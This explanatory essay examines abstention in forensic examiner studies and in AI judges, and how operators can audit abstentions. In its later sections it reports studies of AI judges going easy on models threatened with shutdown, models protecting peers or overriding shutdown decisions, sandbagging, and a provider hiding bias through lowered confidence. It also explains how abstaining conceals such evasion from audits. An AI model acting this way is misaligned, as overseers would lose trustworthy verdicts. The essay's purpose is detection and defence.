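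Whether an error rate counts inconclusive results matters less when they are rarer. In a handwriting study, examiners wrongly matched samples from different writers 114 times in 3,713 decisions, a rate of 3.1 percent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that leaving out the 547 inconclusive decisions would raise the rate to 3.6 percent. Inconclusive results were much more common in a large FBI Laboratory study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). It put false positives below 1 percent, but according to *A call for open science in forensics*, well over 40 percent of its comparisons were inconclusive.

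Khan and Carriquiry estimated what the missing decisions might have been in a study of palm prints. Researchers had sent 226 examiners a total of 4,972 pairs of prints from different people. The examiners reached a definite conclusion on 1,785 of the pairs and made 12 false identifications. The published error rate was 0.7 percent with inconclusive results excluded and 0.4 percent with them counted as correct. Khan and Carriquiry fitted a model in which examiners may be less likely to answer when they would be wrong. Their estimated error rate was 8.4 percent with inconclusive results counted as correct and 28 percent with them treated as missing.

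The 28 percent is a possible figure and doesn't establish what examiners would have done. The model had to fill in nearly two thirds of the decisions, including those for pairs that examiners judged unfit for comparison or never returned, and Khan and Carriquiry had trouble fitting the model. The worst-case limits for the same data run from 0.2 to 64 percent, so the data alone can neither confirm nor rule out the estimate.

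It is also unclear whether the prints that examiners called "inconclusive" were the hard ones. When one palm-print examiner called a pair inconclusive, another reached a decision on the same pair 61 percent of the time. Only three of the 12 false identifications were on pairs that most examiners called inconclusive. Training plays a part too, as *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* found large differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms.

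*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) proposes using the pattern of inconclusive verdicts across examiners to attribute them to the items or the examiners. If all examiners find the same items inconclusive, the items are the likely cause. If some examiners constantly answer "inconclusive" and others never do, the cause is more likely to be the examiners, and the method treats the share attributed to them as potential errors. An operator could do the same with several AI judges that evaluate the same items.

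### In defence of "inconclusive"

Defenders of the "inconclusive" category in forensic science argue that an inconclusive result can't be an error because it makes no claim about where the evidence came from. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, point out that they don't count it as correct either, so it adds nothing to the rate of true positives or true negatives. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* uses decision theory to argue that "inconclusive" can be defined as precisely as "identification" or "exclusion". Chow's rule defines abstention in the same way, as the choice with the lowest expected loss.

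*Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive result to the detection limit of a toxicology test, below which the instrument can't measure a substance. Old or damaged evidence may not contain the answer, and forcing an examiner to choose would produce a finding that the evidence doesn't support. The paper accepts that an inconclusive result can indicate a form of error when the evidence did contain the answer. In the laboratory it describes, examiners must record the reason for an inconclusive result, and a second examiner checks it.

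Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, agree that an inconclusive result is neither right nor wrong, but conclude that error rates are the wrong measure. A method that returns "inconclusive" every time has an error rate of zero even though it is useless. They recommend publishing the full table of outcomes for same-source and different-source comparisons, like the one from Guyll and colleagues above. They judge separately whether an examiner should have reached a conclusion in a particular case, by checking whether the examiner followed the procedure.

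The full table also shows that an abstention carries information. Guyll and colleagues used about equal numbers of same-gun and different-gun comparisons, yet for one of their two gun models, 145 of the 148 inconclusive results came from different-gun comparisons. A jury that treated "inconclusive" as neutral would miss evidence in the suspect's favour. Likewise, in the opening example, an abstention multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by 19.

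### Auditing the abstentions

The most direct remedy is to draw a random sample of the abstained items and have the best available judges decide them, with as much time and evidence as they need. Even a small sample helps a great deal. Take the judge with 80 percent coverage and 95 percent selective accuracy, and suppose it also records a best guess whenever it abstains. Experts check 100 abstained items and find that 60 of the guesses were right. Estimated overall accuracy is then

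$$0.76 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.88,$$

with a margin of sampling error of about 2 points either way. Before the audit, the range was 20 points wide. The margin is small because any error in the estimate affects only a fifth of the items.

The sample has to be random, because if reviewers pick the items they can settle quickly, the audit will again cover the easier cases. Experts may also be unable to decide some items, and leaving those out would repeat the original mistake. If they can't decide 10 of the 100 and 60 of the other 90 guesses are right, the operator should report accuracy as a range of 88 to 90 percent, before sampling error.

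Audits can also change what they measure if the judge recognises them. Houston's crime laboratory mixes samples with known answers into its normal work. Examiners called a higher percentage of these samples inconclusive when they recognised them as tests, according to a 2025 analysis reported by Undark (2026). A judge's abstention rate on obvious test items may therefore differ from its rate in daily use.

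Breaking the results down by topic and difficulty takes less work, because it needs no new verdicts on the abstained items. The physicians who rated medical answers, for example, abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Guyll and colleagues compared two gun models, one of which leaves fewer marks on cartridge cases. When inconclusive results were left out, examiners recognised almost 100 percent of same-gun pairs for both models. Including the inconclusive results lowered the figure to 87 percent for the harder model and 99 percent for the easier one, a difference the usual error rate had hidden.

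A breakdown by category can't show what happens within a category. If a judge abstains on 40 percent of biology questions, the operator knows to look at biology, but not whether the harmful questions are among that 40 percent. The breakdown is most useful for deciding where to take a larger random sample.

### Recording a best guess

Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, would abolish the verdict "inconclusive". Forensic examiners would have to choose between identification and elimination, and state their confidence on an eight-point scale. Albright argues that it is circular to cite low error rates that leave out inconclusive results, because examiners do well on the comparisons they find easy. In his simulated example, including the inconclusive zone more than doubles the average error rate.

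Under this proposal, tests with known answers would show how often each examiner is right at each level of confidence, and a court could use that record to interpret the examiner's confidence in a real case. Albright argues that the jury, rather than the examiner, should decide how much certainty is enough. However, the record may not apply to evidence of a different quality. In another of his simulations, an examiner who kept the same standards for weathered cartridge cases as for fresh ones was much less accurate at the same stated confidence. Albright thinks experienced examiners would adjust their standards, but this still needs testing.

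A developer can let a judge abstain and still record its best guess. The abstention determines what happens to the item, and the guess goes into a separate field that only auditors use. The judge abstains too readily if auditors find that its guesses are right 94 percent of the time, but its abstentions were sensible if the guesses are right half the time on yes-or-no questions.

Asking for guesses after an abstention has drawbacks. People who have already answered "can't tell" may not try hard, so their guesses could understate what they know. Raters may also abstain less to avoid the follow-up question. Asking it after only a random fraction of abstentions would reduce this effect. The developer must also keep the guesses out of the training data, because training on them would in effect make the form forced choice.

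### Do abstentions reveal the hard cases?

Supporters of abstention can reply that forced choice would hide the hard cases among the other verdicts without making them any easier. Suppose the judge in the opening example had to decide the 60 outputs it abstained on, and got half of the harmful ones and half of the good ones right. It would catch 33 of the 50 harmful outputs, and the other 17 would be among the roughly 950 outputs it passed. A reviewer checking those 950 at random would find about one harmful output in every 56, compared with one in every two among the 60 abstentions. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the harmful outputs among the abstentions, the system would catch 42 of the 50.

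This is a strong argument for marking doubtful items, but Albright's confidence scale would mark them too. A forced verdict with a reliable confidence score leads reviewers to the same 60 outputs and also records the judge's guess. Explicit abstention has a practical advantage, because software can easily drop a confidence score and act on the verdict, but when there is no verdict the operator has to choose a default.

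Neither format flags a judge's confident errors. The models that relied on chest tubes often made their mistakes with high confidence, and most false palm-print identifications were on pairs that the majority of examiners thought they could decide. An operator who audits only the abstentions will miss these errors, so the random sample has to include accepted verdicts too.

The reply also depends on someone acting on the abstentions. If the system releases the 60 outputs without review, it catches 36 percent of the harm, compared with 66 percent under forced choice.

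## Abstaining on purpose to avoid a verdict

Strategic abstention is when a judge could give a sound verdict but declines to for a purpose of its own. Better evidence and clearer guidelines won't stop it, because the judge already has what it needs to decide. If an audit finds that a judge could have decided most of the items it abstained on, the judge may have been abstaining strategically, or it may have been too cautious.

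Whether strategic abstention works depends on what the operator does with undecided items. If the operator releases them, a judge can abstain to let a harmful output through without calling it safe. A judge can also abstain to hold back a good output without calling it harmful, if the operator blocks or delays undecided items.

| Actor | Motive | What an observer sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
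| A rater | Saving effort or avoiding blame | "Can't tell" on tiring or risky items | Similar behaviour in surveys and at a bank |
| An AI judge | Sparing another AI system a bad verdict | Refusals or mild verdicts when that system has something to lose | Experiments show leniency, but not its cause |
| An institution | Turning people away without openly refusing them | "Uncertain" results that gather on one group | A working demonstration by researchers |
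| A model in training | None needed, if training rewards outputs that escape a bad verdict | Outputs that the judge can assess less and less often | Mainly an argument from incentives |

### Raters who save effort or avoid blame

A rater who clicks "can't tell" to save effort is satisficing. A rater who wants to avoid blame may instead read the item and form a view but not report it, as some of Brown and Pope's Mechanical Turk workers seem to have done.

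A case from banking shows how such behaviour can stay hidden in a large organization. American mortgage lenders must ask most applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and record when an applicant chooses not to answer. According to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* (2023), a notice from the US regulator for consumer finance, hundreds of the bank's loan officers didn't ask and recorded that the applicants had chosen not to answer. Banking Dive reports that the bank found 113 officers whose applicants had supposedly all declined to give their race or ethnicity in the first three months of 2020. A wider search found another 290 officers with the same pattern over a three-month period.

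The bank replied that it had collected the data properly in more than 99 percent of applications, and that fewer of its applicants withheld their race than the industry average. Both claims could be true even if the regulator's findings were correct. Suppose 100 officers handle 100 applications each. Four of them record "declined" for every applicant, and 5 percent of the other officers' applicants really do decline. The overall rate is then 8.8 percent, which would still be better than an industry average of 10 percent, and the four officers would show up only in a breakdown by officer.

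The regulator doesn't explain in its notice why the officers skipped the question. They may have wanted to save time or avoid an awkward moment, and a rater could have either motive.

### AI judges that go easy on other AI systems

In 2026, several studies tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when another system's future depends on them. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models label 1,520 replies as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw the same replies four times, once with no mention of consequences. In each of the other three runs, the instructions gave a different consequence: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or release to millions of users for high scores.

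The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1 percent of a set of subtly harmful replies unsafe when the instructions mentioned no consequences and 23.3 percent when they mentioned the release.

Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of a release to make judges stricter, and they call the result a paradox. But leniency benefits the judged model in all three conditions, so the pattern is consistent with a judge that favours the model. The judge could also be reacting to any added text marked as important. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include a neutral message of similar length.

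The effect also looks smaller in the detailed results than in the paper's summary. The summary gives average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety datasets, but the detailed figures for those datasets work out at 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of 72 comparisons, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't change. The release message made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter on subtly harmful replies from the second dataset.

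The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Some of these should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero may mean the search didn't work.

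Leniency can also arise when nothing is at stake. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presents it in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. On a coding test, the chance that a working change got a higher rating than a faulty one fell from 99 to 89 percent when the model rated its work in the same turn. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

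Khullar and colleagues doubt that this bias has the same causes as deliberate collusion between AI systems, although the result for the operator can be similar. The bias is also simpler to fix than collusion, because the operator can have the judge assess each action in a new conversation.

Other experiments give the judge a history with the system it assesses. In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, five models biased their evaluations in favour of another AI agent that faced shutdown, and did so more when past collaboration had gone well. The 50 runs per condition are enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. Four of the models were also tested with a human colleague who might lose their job, and they protected the person about as much, so the leniency doesn't seem to be specific to other AI systems.

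Some models refused the task instead because they considered the shutdown unethical. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* likewise found that four models facing shutdown decisions fell into three groups: those that overrode the decision, those that refused on principle and those that complied. An open refusal causes the operator less trouble than an inflated score, because the operator knows to ask another judge. This doesn't hold if the software records the refusal as an ordinary abstention.

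### A refusal disguised as uncertainty

Institutions can use abstention strategically. A lender that openly rejects a certain group of applicants may attract a regulator's attention. If its model returns "uncertain" for them instead, the lender can put them through a long review until many give up. In the clearest demonstration of strategic abstention, *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while its answers stay just as accurate.

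The table shows three of their tests. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy over all the data.

| Task | Chosen group | Accuracy for the group, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a borrower repay? | Under 35, low credit score, loan for home improvement | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9, 2.9 points |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Married people in professional jobs | 76.3%, 76.3% | 1.1, 2.3 points |
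| How old is the person in a photograph? | White men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7, 17.3 points |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. A calibration test can expose the manipulation because the model is right about the chosen group much more often than its confidence suggests. The defence works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies reference data, which consists of cases with known answers.
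2. The provider commits to one model and runs it on these cases. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that this model really produced the results without revealing how the model works.
3. The protocol sorts the cases by confidence and checks whether confidence and accuracy differ by more than an agreed amount at any level. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

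Without the proof, the provider could send the auditor made-up confidence scores.

Each confidence level should be checked separately because an overall average can hide a small group. Suppose the reference data has 10,000 cases, 200 of them from the chosen group. The model is 55 percent confident about these 200 and right about 94 percent of them. This 39-point gap adds only 0.8 points to the average gap across all cases. If another 600 cases have the same confidence and the model is right about 55 percent of those, the gap at that level is still about 10 points. An auditor who already suspected this group could test it alone and see the full 39-point gap.

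The defence works only if the reference data covers the affected group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group's cases from the reference data. As with the questions about drug doses, a random sample may contain too few cases from a small group. Models are often badly calibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty.

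The proof takes longer for larger models. It took 0.4 seconds per borrower on a laptop, but an estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or almost four days for a thousand photographs. Most AI judges are far larger than the model that assessed the photographs, so proofs for them would take even longer.

A company that supplies an AI judge could lower the judge's confidence on a competitor's outputs, so that those outputs would wait for human review while the judge's accuracy remained good. The experiments show that this is possible with fairly small models, but they don't show that any company has done it.

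### Outputs that no judge can assess

Training can reward a model for answers that make the judge abstain, even if the model didn't plan this, much as a debater can learn to force an undecided verdict. Suppose an AI judge grades answers on four equally weighted criteria, one of which is whether the sources support the claims. An answer that meets the other three but misquotes its sources scores 75 percent. If the answer instead cites documents the judge can't open, the judge has to return "cannot assess" on that criterion. *Autorubric*'s SKIP setting then drops the criterion from the total, and the score rises to 100 percent.

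Training would reward the model for citing documents that nobody can check. Counting the criterion as failed removes this reward, since both answers then score 75 percent. But it also lowers the score of an honest answer whose sources are behind a paywall. A better solution is to require sources the judge can open, so the model can earn the points by making its work easier to check.

The case for worrying about this rests mainly on such incentives. Rabanser and colleagues mention a related attack, studied by Lorenz and others in 2023, in which outsiders tamper with a system's training data so that it abstains on many inputs and needs more human review. Those abstentions come from deliberate tampering, however, rather than from a habit the model learns from its reward.

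An operator might first notice that the judge's coverage falls during training while the model's scores rise. The model may be avoiding verdicts, or it may have begun to attempt harder problems. To find out which, the operator can have the same judge assess an older model's answers to the same questions. If it can decide 95 percent of the older answers but only 70 percent of the new ones, the questions alone can't explain the difference. The new answers may be better and more complicated, or they may be needlessly hard to check. A stronger judge would have to read some of them to find out.

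### Why forced choice doesn't solve the problem

Removing the option to abstain doesn't stop a judge from giving a wrong verdict on purpose. The judges in *Context Over Content* could only answer "safe" or "unsafe", and they still became more lenient. But a judge can often hide its evasion more easily by abstaining, because nobody scores an abstention as an error.

Suppose a judge would normally get 950 of 1,000 items right, including 30 harmful outputs that it now sets out to spare.

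| What the judge does with the 30 | Coverage | Accuracy of its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives honest verdicts | 100% | 95.0% |
| Calls them safe | 100% | 92.0% |
| Abstains | 97% | 94.8% |

If the judge calls the 30 outputs safe, its accuracy drops by 3 points, and an auditor who checks a random tenth of its verdicts will find about three of the false ones. If the judge abstains on those outputs instead, its accuracy hardly changes, and its coverage of 97 percent looks normal.

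A judge can protect harmful outputs by abstaining only if the operator releases undecided outputs. If those outputs go to a reviewer who recognises the harmful ones, the judge can protect them only by giving false verdicts, which auditors can catch. Banning abstention also leaves the judge no other way to protect them, but it makes honest judges guess when they are unsure, and their guesses are recorded as verdicts.

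### Planted items with known answers

An operator can mix items with known answers into a judge's normal work and see whether it abstains unusually often on one kind. Suppose a judge normally abstains on 6 percent of items. The operator plants 20 clearly harmful outputs from one company's model, and the judge abstains on six of them. The expected number is 1.2. The probability of six or more by chance is

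$$P(X \geq 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.06^k \, 0.94^{20-k} \approx 0.0009,$$

or less than once in a thousand such tests.

This rules out bad luck, but the judge may honestly find this kind of item difficult. If honest judges abstain on 15 percent of such outputs, about 7 percent of tests will have six or more abstentions. The operator should therefore give the same 20 items to other judges, or to the same judge with the company's name removed. However, an operator who tests 50 kinds of item has about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one result this extreme by luck.

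Twenty items are also too few to catch a modest bias. A judge that abstains on 20 percent of one kind of item, more than three times its normal rate, will abstain at least six times in only about a fifth of tests. The planted items must look like ordinary work, because a judge can behave differently if it recognises them, as some of Houston's forensic examiners did.

### Best guesses after an abstention

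Best guesses can show that a judge abstains too readily, and they can also expose a judge that hides what it knows by answering wrongly on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that neuropsychologists use a similar method to test whether patients are exaggerating their symptoms. On questions with two possible answers, someone who doesn't know the answers will be right about half the time, so someone who is right much less often must know them and be avoiding them. With 20 such questions, guessing produces four or fewer right answers only about 0.6 percent of the time.

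A score near 50 percent, however, doesn't prove that the judge was honest, because it could have answered at random on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested small language models that were told to do badly. They tended to pick the answer in a particular position rather than systematically avoid the right answers. This gives a score near chance if the answers are in random order. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tries to detect this preference for a position, but acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of an honest one.

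### Comparing abstention rates and checking reasons

Comparing raters' abstention rates would have exposed the loan officers. The comparison works best if the operator assigns items at random, so that nobody can blame a high rate on an unusually hard batch.

For AI judges, the operator can match outputs exactly by presenting the same output twice under different names. Suppose a judge abstains on 16 outputs only when the label names its own developer's model, and on four only when the label names a competitor's. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur by chance in about 0.6 percent of tests. The operator doesn't need to know the right verdicts to run this test.

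A high abstention rate on one topic doesn't show that a judge is abstaining on purpose to avoid a verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 AI judges which of two passages better answered a question about COVID-19. A Claude Sonnet model declined 24.7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1 percent, while the other 23 judges never declined. Neither model declined any items in the study's other three tasks. A safety filter reacting to the topic is a more likely explanation than strategy, because the passages came from a public research collection and no AI system's future depended on the verdicts.

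Asking for a reason gives the operator something to check. If a judge claims that a source is missing, a program can test whether the judge received it. If a rater claims that a criterion is ambiguous, the operator can ask other raters to apply it to the same item without telling them about the abstention. Similarly, the order against Bank of America requires the bank to record and audit phone applications, which will show whether officers really asked the question. A reason such as "I'm not confident enough" is much harder to check, so forms should ask what information or expertise was missing.

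### When nobody knows the right answer

Planted items and best guesses are only useful if someone knows the right verdicts. If no expert can yet confirm or refute a new kind of argument that an AI system is safe, an honest judge and a strategic one may both answer "can't tell", give the same reason and offer a guess that nobody can check. Good behaviour on planted items doesn't show that a judge is honest about such arguments, because planted items are usually easier and abstaining on them is riskier for a strategic judge.

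A judge can also abstain to avoid verdicts without changing its overall abstention rate. If it would honestly abstain on 60 of 1,000 items, it could guess on 30 of those and abstain on 30 others to avoid giving a verdict, which keeps its rate at 6 percent. Comparing abstention rates between groups of items might reveal the swap, but not if the 30 avoided items are spread across many groups.

Swapping the names on outputs can expose deliberate abstention even when nobody knows the right answer, but only if the judge is reacting to the name. It can miss a judge that recognises a model by its style or reacts to what the output contains. Another check is to ask several judges with no stake in the result. If they decide the item easily and agree, the first judge's abstention looks suspicious. If they can't decide either, the first judge may have been honest, or it may have chosen an item on which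 abstaining would look normal.

An operator who can't detect a strategic abstention can still make it less useful. Gupta and colleagues suggest keeping judges unaware of what their verdicts will lead to. The operator can also choose a judge unconnected to the system under review, and a default for abstentions that doesn't benefit whoever might want to avoid the verdict. For example, if a judge might favour an AI agent built on the same model, the agent's action should wait when the judge abstains. If a company's judge might be used against a competitor, its abstentions should go promptly to an independent reviewer, so that the company can't use "uncertain" to delay the competitor's outputs.
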